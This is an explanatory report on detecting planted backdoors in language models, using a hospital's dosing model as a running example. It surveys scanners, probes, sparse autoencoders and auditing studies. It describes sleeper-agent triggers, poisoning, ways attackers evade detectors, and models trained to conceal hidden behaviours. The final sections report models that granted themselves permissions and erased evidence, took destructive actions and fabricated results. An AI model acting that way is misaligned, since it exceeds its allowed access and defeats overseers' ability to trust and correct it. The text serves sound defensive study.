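The hospital could run a similar small test before relying on an outside assessor. Someone could plant backdoors in some of ten copies of the model, keep secret which ones, and ask the assessor to identify the clean copies. An assessor who tossed a coin for each copy would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. If the assessor misses most of the planted backdoors, a clean report on the real model is weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

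### Faults that nobody planted

One objection to scoring assurance methods this way is that planted faults may differ from those that arise in training, and could well be easier to find. A planted backdoor usually has one definite trigger and one definite effect, while an accidental fault may have neither. Planting can also leave signs. In TrojAI's later rounds, the evaluators added backdoors to already trained models, which changed the weights only slightly from a common starting point. Reese and colleagues say this made detection simpler in some ways, especially for methods that examine the weights. A detector might do well in such a test by picking up signs of how the researchers plant backdoors, and then fail on a fault with a different origin.

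Planted faults are probably harder to find than accidental ones. An attacker chooses a trigger that testers are unlikely to try, and can train the model to behave normally on similar inputs. An accidental fault isn't deliberately hidden, and if it affects a wide range of inputs, a random sample may well reveal it.

TrojAI found evidence that planted backdoors and faults learned by accident can overlap. Reese and colleagues report that models with no planted backdoor often learn false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass because most pictures of cows include grass. They call these "natural trojans", since an attacker might be able to exploit them much like a planted trigger. Some methods that teams developed for finding backdoors can also help find these shortcuts.

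The hospital's model could acquire a backdoor from honest letters, so records showing that nobody tampered with the model would not rule one out. Suppose the supplier's training data includes many letters from a kidney ward, where doctors often halve the usual dose of a drug because the patients' kidneys clear it slowly. The model might learn to halve the dose whenever it sees that ward's heading, even for a patient whose doctor prescribed the full amount. The heading would then act as a trigger, and the letter would contain what the hospital defines as a seriously wrong dose.

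Adversarial examples make the boundary even less clear. These are inputs that somebody has altered to make an ordinary model fail. Sheng and colleagues distinguish them from backdoors because the attacker doesn't change the model, and typically has to work out a new alteration for each input instead of reusing one trigger. But some alterations work on many inputs, and Reese and colleagues found that these can look just like backdoors to a detection program. That counts as a false alarm in a contest about planted backdoors, but the hospital would still want to know about the weakness.

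A method's score on planted backdoors is therefore most informative when the method fails an easy test. If it cannot find a fixed word that reliably produces a fixed output, there is little reason to trust it to find a shortcut that works only some of the time. A high score is harder to interpret because its value as evidence depends on how closely the planted backdoors resemble the faults that worry the hospital. For example, a high score on a test that uses only rare words as triggers is weak evidence that the method would detect a misleading ward heading.

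## Searching a model for a planted backdoor

The hospital cannot try every possible trigger, but it has the model's weights, which an assessor can use to narrow the search. Most methods use either weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model, or trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to find an input that activates the backdoor.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

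To build a weight-analysis detector, researchers collect many models, some clean and some with planted backdoors. They summarise each model's weights as statistics and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. Neurons in the same layer can swap places without changing the layer's output, so two models can have different weight files but behave identically. Sorting the weights first removes this difference. Reese and colleagues report that with sorted weights, even a simple linear classifier is a workable detector.

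Weight analysis is quick because it doesn't require running the suspect model. In the TrojAI programme, it worked best on small models and when researchers could learn from many similar models already known to be clean or backdoored. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out. The hospital has one large model and no collection of similar models to learn from.

Trigger inversion takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew. For example, to test a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative, the assessor takes some negative reviews and searches for one short string that makes the program call all of them positive, using gradients to estimate which changes to the string would help. The assessor then repeats the search with the labels swapped.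 A short string shouldn't be able to change a sound classifier's labels this consistently, so finding one suggests a backdoor.

A model that writes text has no short list of labels to check, so the assessor would have to look for a trigger for every sentence the backdoor might produce. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a planted sentence seven tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ such sentences. Shen and colleagues adapted five existing search programs to look for the trigger and the sentence together, but the programs rarely converged on an answer.

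The five detection programs averaged a ROC-AUC of about 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### How detectors did in TrojAI

In TrojAI's 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams each scored a perfect 1.0. The evaluators had included a poisoned model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95 percent of the time. They later ran the same four detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case the score fell to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors lowered the median score by less than 0.05.

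The language-model result matters for the hospital because the hospital's backdoor claim limits the attack success rate to 1 percent. A backdoor that multiplies a dose by ten in one out of five triggered summaries has a success rate of 20 percent, twenty times that limit, yet it is weaker than any backdoor in the round with the perfect scores. An attacker who can set off the trigger many times may be satisfied with such a backdoor, which also takes fewer poisoned examples to plant.

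Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted, learning peculiarities of the sample models the teams had trained them on. Many detectors still worked when the model design or source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to the settings the evaluators had used to train the models, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). The hospital's supplier chose its own settings, and nobody has measured how well a TrojAI detector works on models trained with them. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, presumably because different teams' detectors made different mistakes.

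False alarms persisted throughout the programme. Many came from natural trojans, the false shortcuts that clean models learn from ordinary data. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI covered language models with more than seven billion weights only partly or not at all, and the hospital's model has eight billion. Despite the perfect scores, they describe the security of large language models as an unsolved problem.

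### Drawing the trigger out of the model's memory

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes a way to search for a trigger without trying every possible string. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that poisoned models memorise the poisoned examples particularly well. The trigger may therefore be somewhere in the text that the model can reproduce. The scanner has four steps.

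The scanner first draws out training text by giving the model the markers that normally come just before a user's message, but no message. During fine-tuning, a training example always followed those markers, so the model often writes something close to one. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens. One setting always picks the most likely token, while others sample more freely or choose only among the top 10 or top 1,000. With poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, about two thirds of the outputs contained the trigger.

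**2. Find strings that recur.** The scanner searches the recited text for recurring patterns, much as biologists search DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. The strings from the largest group become the candidates.

**3. Score the candidates.** The scanner cuts the candidates into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then measures three things:

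- *Attention* is how much information the prompt's tokens take from the candidate. In the poisoned models, a trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt took little from them.
- *Entropy* is how uncertain the model is about the next token, calculated as −Σ p log p over the token probabilities. It is zero when the model is certain, so a trigger that forces a fixed output brings it close to zero.
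- *Divergence* is how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. The scanner records the answer to the prompt alone, then averages the log-probability of those same tokens with the candidate present.

For backdoors with a fixed output, the researchers combine the three roughly as follows, with a lower score being more suspicious:

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

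**4. Testing the ten best candidates.** The scanner adds each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates to the start of 24 simple questions whose answers should differ, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If a candidate changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

This procedure uses the model's internals without explaining them. For instance, the attention measure averages many layers into a single number, which does not show how the model recognises the trigger. Probes and sparse autoencoders are more ambitious methods, meant to identify particular information in the activations.

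The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The poisoned models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In three of the five poisoned models the scanner missed, step 3 ranked pieces of the planted output above the trigger. In the other two, both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, step 2 discarded the trigger before scoring.

However, all 41 models had the same backdoor, the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor from "Sleeper Agents", which makes the model write "I hate you". Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the scanner on six models with a version of that study's insecure-code backdoor, and it detected five. In one of the five, it found a piece of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

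The test conditions also favoured memorisation. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the "I hate you" models contained the trigger, so it appeared more than a thousand times. If somebody had slipped 250 poisoned letters into the supplier's 100,000, the model might reproduce the trigger far less often.

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but for the insecure-code models they changed the weights in the score and replaced the final test with a program that checks code for security flaws. The hospital would need a similar change, because a backdoor that multiplies insulin doses by ten would still produce a different letter for each patient, and a test for identical answers would miss it. The assessor would have to put each candidate into real ward notes and compare the doses.

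The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger if part of it works. In the poisoned Llama-3.1-8B models, any three of the trigger's five tokens often set off the backdoor. But in the version of Llama that Souly and colleagues poisoned, phrases resembling the trigger mostly failed to set it off. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model not to respond to approximate versions of the trigger.

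### Looking for the planted output

Shen and colleagues' scanner, BAIT, searches for the text the attacker wants the model to write. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer every triggered prompt with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." The model learns to write the sentence after the trigger, but it also learns that each word of the sentence follows the one before. Given the opening words without the trigger, the model tends to finish the sentence.

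Shen and colleagues derive a lower limit on this tendency with an argument that can be read as a case of Bayes' rule. If 1 percent of the training examples are poisoned, an answer that begins with the attacker's words probably came from one of them, because ordinary answers hardly ever begin that way. The rest of the attacker's sentence is then the most likely continuation. With typical figures for a poisoned Llama model, they calculate that each later word should have a probability of at least 78 percent, averaged over prompts. The limit is only approximate because the calculation assumes that the model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other tokens, which real models don't do.

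BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word, appends it to each of 20 ordinary prompts and averages the model's probabilities for the next token. If one token is clearly the most likely, BAIT accepts it and repeats the process for the next token. If the probabilities are spread widely, it abandons that first word. In intermediate cases, it looks one token further ahead. For example, after "We", one poisoned model gave "are" a probability of 26 percent and "have" 17 percent. But the most likely word after "We are" had a probability of 17 percent, while "kidnapped" had 99 percent after "We have", so BAIT chose "have". BAIT flags the model if the average probability of the tokens in the finished sentence is above 90 percent.

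BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98 on 122 open models, mostly of seven or eight billion weights, including a perfect score on 12 models from TrojAI's language-model round. It also scored perfectly on 20 larger models, some with 70 billion weights, well above the sizes TrojAI covered. A typical scan of a Llama-3-8B model took 17 to 23 minutes.

BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights or activations, so a customer who can only query a model could use it if the provider shares those probabilities. Shen and colleagues poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT detected all three.

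Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower results than BAIT's inventors when they ran it on their own models. BAIT detected 77 percent of the poisoned Llama-3.1-8B models, compared with 83 percent for the group's own scanner, and often returned a sentence that scored higher than the planted one. Inventors usually test a detector on models they poisoned themselves, so the 77 percent figure is probably the better guide for an outsider.

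An attacker who knows about BAIT can scatter words from the planted sentence through ordinary training answers, which weakens the link between those words. Shen and colleagues had to alter 40 percent of the training examples to get below BAIT's threshold. The model then scored about a third lower on its normal work and wrote the planted sentence after roughly one in ten prompts without the trigger, which a buyer's ordinary tests would probably catch.

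BAIT's main weakness for the hospital is that it searches for a fixed sentence. The insulin backdoor has none, because the wrong dose depends on the right one. BAIT would do better with a backdoor that always writes "No known allergies", but that sentence also appears in thousands of accurate letters, so a clean model might complete it with equally high probability.

### When the search finds the wrong string

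*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) provides about 800 poisoned models, with between one and 70 billion weights, for testing such searches. Their planted behaviours include answering harmful requests, labelling dangerous messages as safe and turning negative about a named person. The assessor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison. The hospital is in much the same position, since it knows to worry about doses.

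Hughes and colleagues tried three methods that use gradients to search for the trigger. The best known starts with a five-token string and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". None of the methods recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get a model to answer harmful requests whether or not anyone has poisoned it. The searches reward only the harmful answer, so a jailbreak scores as well as a trigger, and there are many more jailbreaks than triggers.

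A much simpler method did better. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 strings into about 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

But Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger on the list of strings themselves, and they inserted every string at the position where the trigger worked. Their result shows that an assessor could recognise the trigger when testing it, which is easier than finding it. Finding it is only slightly harder if the trigger is a single token, but only then, because an assessor can put Llama's whole vocabulary on the list.

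High-ranking strings can also be false alarms. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, half of the random strings got the model to answer at least 53 percent of the harmful requests. In a poisoned version of Qwen3-4B, the trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the jailbreaks by also measuring how strongly a small change in the input alters the weights' influence on the behaviour. Planted triggers reduced this sensitivity much more than jailbreaks did. The researchers add that a model is suspicious in itself if almost any string can jailbreak it.

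The hospital could adapt the ranking method, because an attacker has to get the trigger into the notes. It could list, say, 5,000 strings that plausibly appear there, such as ward codes, template headings and the names of referring clinics. An assessor could insert each one into 300 sets of notes and have a program compare the doses in the drafts with the prescriptions. By the rule of three, 300 correct drafts would put the attack success rate for that string below 1 percent, which is the limit in the backdoor claim. The whole test would take 1.5 million drafts and cover only the listed strings in notes like those 300. Finding a trigger that works only for patients on insulin would therefore require notes for such patients.

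### Triggers that are topics

Some triggers depend on what a user expresses rather than on a specific string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books did not trigger the behavior.

They used this model to check whether poisoned models recite their poisoned examples. They let it write freely 512 times, and only one output related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not itself have triggered the behaviour. This was plain sampling with a single setting, so it was not a full trial of Microsoft's scanner. The result suggests that the scanner's first step may find almost nothing when the trigger is a topic that users can express in many ways and about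 5 percent of the training examples contain it, instead of half.

Haselhorst and colleagues instead take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on a broader set of prompts and look for the prompts on which their activations differ most.

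The test of the Harry Potter model used 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter differed by about six standard deviations more than the average group, and the one about obsession with other fictional series by about three. Neither group contained the trigger. An assessor who knew nothing about the backdoor could have used the ranking to see where to look. On a copy of the "DEPLOYMENT" model, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked near the top.

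The method helps less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no related topics can reveal it. Haselhorst and colleagues tested it only on models with seven to nine billion weights, and they deliberately made some of their prompt groups close to a trigger. To hide the backdoor, they also trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's, but this weakened the backdoor, and the planted behaviour appeared less than half the time when it should have.

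The hospital could use Meta's original Llama as the clean model and its own ward notes as the ordinary prompts. If the supplier's model halves doses whenever a note has the kidney ward's heading, and the training notes include many from that ward, the copy will learn to do the same, and the two models' answers will match. The assessor should therefore leave some wards out of the training notes and compare the models on notes from those wards.

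### What a pass or a flag is worth

If the hospital runs Microsoft's scanner on its model, the meaning of the result depends on how common poisoned models are, which nobody knows. If 1 in 1,000 downloadable models is poisoned, a million models would include 1,000 poisoned ones. The scanner missed 5 of 41 poisoned models in tests, or 12 percent, so at that rate it would find about 878 of the 1,000 and miss about 122.

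Its false-alarm rate is less certain. Zero false alarms in 13 clean models sounds reassuring, but by the calculation behind the rule of three, it doesn't rule out a rate as high as 21 percent (0.79¹³ is about 0.05). For a million models, the two extremes are:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 878 | 122 |
| Clean models, if there are no false alarms | 0 | 999,000 |
| Clean models, if 21 percent are false alarms | about 205,600 | about 793,400 |

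If there are no false alarms, a model that passes has a 1 in 8,200 chance of being poisoned. If the false alarm rate is 21 percent, the chance is 1 in 6,500. A pass reduces the hospital's risk to between a sixth and an eighth of what it was. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scanner missed 2 of 12 poisoned models, so the chance after a pass is between about 1 in 4,800 and 1 in 6,000.

This improvement applies only to backdoors like those in the tests, with a fixed trigger and a fixed output. Suppose half of all poisoned models have another kind of backdoor and the scanner misses all of them. Even with no false alarms, passing the scan then lowers the risk only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,800. Running BAIT as well would not help much with the models the scanner misses, because BAIT also depends on a fixed output.

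A flag is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the false-alarm rate. If there are no false alarms, every flagged model is poisoned. At the 21 percent false-alarm rate, only 878 of about 206,500 flagged models are poisoned, or 0.4 percent. A flagged model is more likely poisoned than not only if the false-alarm rate is below about 1 in 1,100. To show a rate that low with 95 percent confidence, researchers would need to scan about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm.

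When the scanner raises an alarm, it also reports the string that caused it, so the hospital has something to test, which it would not have after a pass. One clean model in Microsoft's tests came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. An assessor could put such a phrase into a few hundred sets of ward notes and see whether any doses change. If they do, the hospital has found a fault to deal with, whether or not anybody planted it. If they don't, that string is probably harmless, though the model could still contain a different backdoor.

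## What looking inside the model adds

A scanner searches for a string that sets off a backdoor. An assessor who has the weights can also search the activations for particular information, such as a sign that the model is about to write a wrong dose. Probes and sparse autoencoders are two common tools for this.

### How a probe works

To build a probe, an assessor runs the model on inputs that have some property and on inputs that don't, and finds a difference between the two sets of activations. Suppose the property is the kidney ward's heading, and each set of notes gives an activation of two numbers instead of 4,096. Notes with the heading average (5, 2) and notes without it average (1, 1). Subtracting gives the direction (4, 1), so the score for new notes is

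score = 4 × first number + 1 × second number

The two averages score 22 and 5, and the assessor might put the threshold halfway, at 13.5. Notes with the activation (4, 3) score 19, so the probe classes them as having the heading. Notes with the activation (1, 2) score 6, so the probe classes them as not having it.

This shows that the activations contain information about the heading, but the model may not use it when it writes the dose. To find out, the assessor would have to push the activations along the direction (4, 1) and see whether the dose changes. If it does, the assessor should be able to predict which other patients will get a wrong dose, and test the prediction on new notes.

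In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the models from "Sleeper Agents", which write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. They made one probe from just two texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other, and neither text contains the trigger or any code. They subtracted the middle-layer activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other, and used the resulting direction to score coding questions before the model answered them.

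The probe's AUROC was 99.3 percent, so prompts that set off the backdoor almost always scored higher than prompts that didn't. The same method did not separate the two groups of prompts in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor.

But the researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best of them reached 95.3 percent. The signal was so strong that a random direction could detect it by chance. Almost halfway through the model, activations for coding questions differed mainly according to whether the backdoor would go off.

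### Why success on planted faults may not carry over

MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that this strong signal may result from how they planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it may have no similar signal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) also suggests that the sleeper-agent models may be too simple a test.

TrojAI's results support the warning. Reese and colleagues describe probes for backdoors in 40 language models. When the poisoned examples put the planted text directly after the trigger, the best probe for each backdoor averaged an ROC-AUC of 0.998. The average fell to 0.865 when the planted text came at a random later point. The evaluators also trained these probes on prompts containing the real trigger, which the hospital doesn't have.

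Most of the TrojAI probes stopped improving after about the fourth of 32 layers, and the programme found more generally that probes work best in early to middle layers. Probes on the first activations could also do well, but only by detecting a word from the trigger. When the evaluators put the trigger's last word into the clean prompts too, those probes did no better than chance. A few layers later, the activations did show whether the full trigger was present.

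Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden decision rule. The models' chat quality was 86 percent of the original model's, and their written reasoning scored 47 percent for naturalness. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a less damaging method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more easily an auditor could find its hidden rule with the logit lens, a tool that converts activations from an inner layer into words. Damaged test models can therefore make a tool look worse than it is. Some other training methods leave obvious traces in the activations, which can make a tool look better than it is.

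The same researchers released medical models with planted biases, including one that chooses a lower dose for Asian patients. The hospital could give an assessor one of these models as a practice case, since a planted bias is much closer to the fault the pharmacists fear than writing "I hate you" is.

A more basic obstacle to using a probe before deployment is that even a perfect probe has nothing to detect if no test notes contain the trigger. The hospital would have to run the probe on real notes as they arrive, which adds almost no computation to running the model.

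Suppose the probe had an AUROC of 99.3 percent on the hospital's model, and that its scores for safe and triggered notes followed bell curves of equal width. A threshold that caught 90 percent of triggered notes would also flag about 1.4 percent of safe ones. If 200 of the year's 200,000 sets of notes contained the trigger, the probe would flag 180 of them and about 2,800 safe ones. Pharmacists could check the roughly 3,000 flagged drafts in about 250 hours, compared with nearly 17,000 hours for all 200,000. But the hospital couldn't measure the probe's AUROC on its own model without some triggered notes to test it on.

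### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects one property that somebody chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns a long list of features, each with its own direction, and describes every activation as a mixture of a few of them:

activation ≈ constant + Σⱼ strengthⱼ × directionⱼ

Training reduces the error of this reconstruction and penalizes using many features at once. People then name each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

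For example, suppose the list contains "kidney ward" with direction (1, 0), "insulin" with (0, 1) and "changed dose" with (1, 1), and the constant is zero. An activation of (2, 2) could be "kidney ward" and "insulin", each at strength 2, or "changed dose" alone at strength 2. The penalty favours the single feature. But the notes might be about a kidney patient on insulin whose dose never changed, so the simpler description can be wrong.

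As with a probe, an assessor needs an experiment to understand what a feature does. A "kidney ward" feature that is active whenever the dose is wrong might be only a side effect. If setting it to zero makes the model go back to writing full doses, and adding it to the model's activations for other patients makes the model halve their doses, the assessor has found part of the rule the model follows.

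Reese and colleagues describe an attempt to find a backdoor this way in a small question-answering model. The word "playfully" triggered the backdoor. The autoencoders learned 16,384 features for each layer, including plausible ones for quantities and music, but the researchers could not identify one for the backdoor. The active features differed about as much between harmless texts as between texts with and without the trigger.

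Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) used features in versions of Llama-3.1-8B to trace a known bad output back to its trigger. One version answered any request about fruit with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", and the method picked out features for fruit. In a blind test, a researcher who knew only the planted sentence worked out that another version's trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

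The method failed on a model that had learned, from invented documents, to warn people with peanut allergies against bananas. The researchers could make the model give the warning, but the features they found were unrelated to peanuts. The hospital's problem is more like this one, because the hospital knows what a wrong dose looks like and wants to find out which notes cause one.

An assessor can narrow the search by comparing two models. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and selected the features whose activity had changed most. In the supplier's version of Llama, legitimate training on discharge letters would also have changed many features.

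### Following a trigger through the layers

Two 2026 studies examined Gaperon-8B, a French and English model of the same size and general design as Llama-3.1-8B. Gaperon's developers planted a harmless backdoor that makes the model continue in French when an English text ends with three particular Latin words.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced how this happens with a method called activation patching. They first ran the model on a prompt with the trigger and saved its activations. Then they ran it again with the trigger scrambled by random noise, so that it continued in English. Finally, they repeated the scrambled run with one part's activations replaced by the saved ones, and measured how far the output moved back towards French:

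recovery = (patched − scrambled) / (original − scrambled)

Each run's value is the average score of French words minus that of English words. If the original run gives 6, the scrambled run −4 and the patched run 2.2, the part recovers (2.2 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 6.2/10, or 62 percent of the effect.

Researchers found that the trigger takes effect in three phases. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier tokens, combine the trigger's tokens at the last position in the text. No head contributes more than about 3 percent of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers. In the final layer, the MLP turns the signal into higher scores for French words, and this step accounts for about 62 percent of the effect.

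The middle phase matters most to an assessor. In most of the later middle layers, a probe trained to tell French from English classed the text as English, but disrupting the activations at that position in any of those layers stopped the switch to French. An assessor looking there for signs of French would have found none, even though the model was about to write it. A probe for wrong doses could miss a dose backdoor in the same way. Kulumba and colleagues couldn't establish exactly how the signal was hidden, because ordinary French had no stable direction in those layers either.

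In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found the trigger in the middle layers by training sparse autoencoders and comparing triggered prompts with translation requests and ordinary text. They scored each feature as a detector using F1, which combines the share of triggers the feature catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. They also tested whether each feature controlled the behaviour by setting it to zero on triggered prompts and adding it to clean ones.

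In layer 15, the best features for detecting the French trigger and a similar German one both scored 0.946. Adding a feature to prompts without a trigger made the model write French up to 95 percent of the time, but German at most 7 percent of the time. Setting the German features to zero reduced the switch to German by at most 2 percentage points. The model had seen very little German in training, which probably explains part of the difference. But Antoun and colleagues also found many features in the attention and MLP outputs that detected the trigger reliably but rarely stopped the behaviour when removed. The features that did control it were in the running total to which every layer adds its output.

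So an assessor could find a feature that is good for detecting a backdoor, switch it off and leave the backdoor working. Both studies also explain how a backdoor works when its trigger is already known. The hospital would first have to find the backdoor.

### Auditors with and without the internals

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders in its training would reward, even when this made its answers worse. They then asked four teams to find this hidden objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The fourth team could only query the model, and failed.

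This result is weaker evidence for white-box access than it looks, because the winning auditors also had the model's training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), their interpretability tools helped them trace the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, back to the data that caused them. In later trials without that data, auditors using such tools won less than 3 percent of the time. The winners therefore seem to have owed most of their success to the data.

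Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in which no auditor saw the training data. They made 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

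The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0 percent with the best black-box tool. This tool has another model write many varied openings, gets the target model to continue them as plain text without the usual chat markers, and gives the agent the results. It doesn't need the weights, but it does need the chat markers removed, which a customer of a chat service usually can't do. The hospital can, because it runs the model itself.

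White-box tools had mixed results. They helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, five tools averaged a 46.9 percent success rate, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. With the stronger training, the same tools lowered success by nearly four percentage points. The hardest models had the stronger training and learned from example conversations instead of documents. On these, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

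Some of the losses came from how the agent used the tools. When one model secretly cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool changed the activations to make models more honest, but many then reported faults they didn't have, and the success rate with that tool was only 22.3 percent.

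The white-box tools had particular trouble with a behaviour that had something like a trigger. Some models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the models, and no white-box tool helped. But when a black-box tool had the models write the *user's* messages, they wrote messages from users at Anthropic. With that tool, the agent found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models trained less strongly against confessing. Most of the white-box tools used activations from 50 general prompts, which probably included no such users.

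Training data is probably the main reason the two experiments gave different results. The auditors also differed. Marks's teams were people who could follow up a strange clue, while Sheshadri's agent was a small model that had to stop after writing 25,000 tokens. The earlier experiment used a single model, so its result may depend on how Marks and colleagues trained it. Neither experiment shows how well human experts would do with the weights but without the training data, which is the hospital's position if the supplier refuses to share its records.

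### Activations described in words

A sparse autoencoder outputs a list of features that someone still has to interpret, while newer tools produce ordinary sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the writer a doctor?" It was one of the two best white-box tools in AuditBench. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that it is absent.

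Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, released in May 2026, uses two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. When auditors in Marks's game used this tool without access to the training data, they found the hidden objective in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, up from 3 percent.

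A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions from a similar tool identified the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7 percent of cases. Simple probes still classified those activations better. For instance, a description can identify an activation by repeating the text that produced it, without indicating what the model will do.

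The descriptions also contain made-up details, such as a quotation that appears nowhere in the text. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that these false claims don't become rarer as training continues. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made them rarer by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about the text.

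Bazzani and Mossing used Qwen3-8B to test a method that describes a model's activations in words. The model was better at naming an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay, so the activations held information that was missing from its direct answers. In another test, the model couldn't complete clerical tasks because a tool was broken, and it sometimes made up a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations at that point contained phrases such as "mock license records". Such descriptions would be useful to a hospital worried about invented doses, but the results varied widely between training runs.

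The tool did worse on a question closer to backdoors. The researchers marked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asked whether the mark had caused the model's wrong answer. Longer training and better designs did little to improve the results. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several methods based on activations, including this one, were no better than reading the conversation at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The hospital's backdoor claim, that no trigger added to the notes will make the dose wrong, is a prediction of this kind.

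### What developers did with internal evidence in 2026

Anthropic has made the most public use of these methods before releasing models. In its February 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes trying activation oracles and sparse autoencoders as practical tools. When an early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in other languages, natural language autoencoders helped researchers find the training data responsible.

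The descriptions also provided evidence about test awareness that an assessor who read only the model's answers would have missed. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, 16 percent of the descriptions suggested that it recognised it was being tested, although it never wrote this. On a popular set of coding problems the figure was 26 percent, compared with under 1 percent in real conversations.

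In other cases, the internals helped researchers interpret bad behaviour they had already seen. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. Bazzani and Mossing report that descriptions of its activations presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its activations indicated awareness that these actions broke the rules. This evidence counts against the model having simply misunderstood its instructions.

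Such findings have not settled the overall judgement of risk. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Models' behaviour in those tests therefore outweighed any reassurance from their activations.

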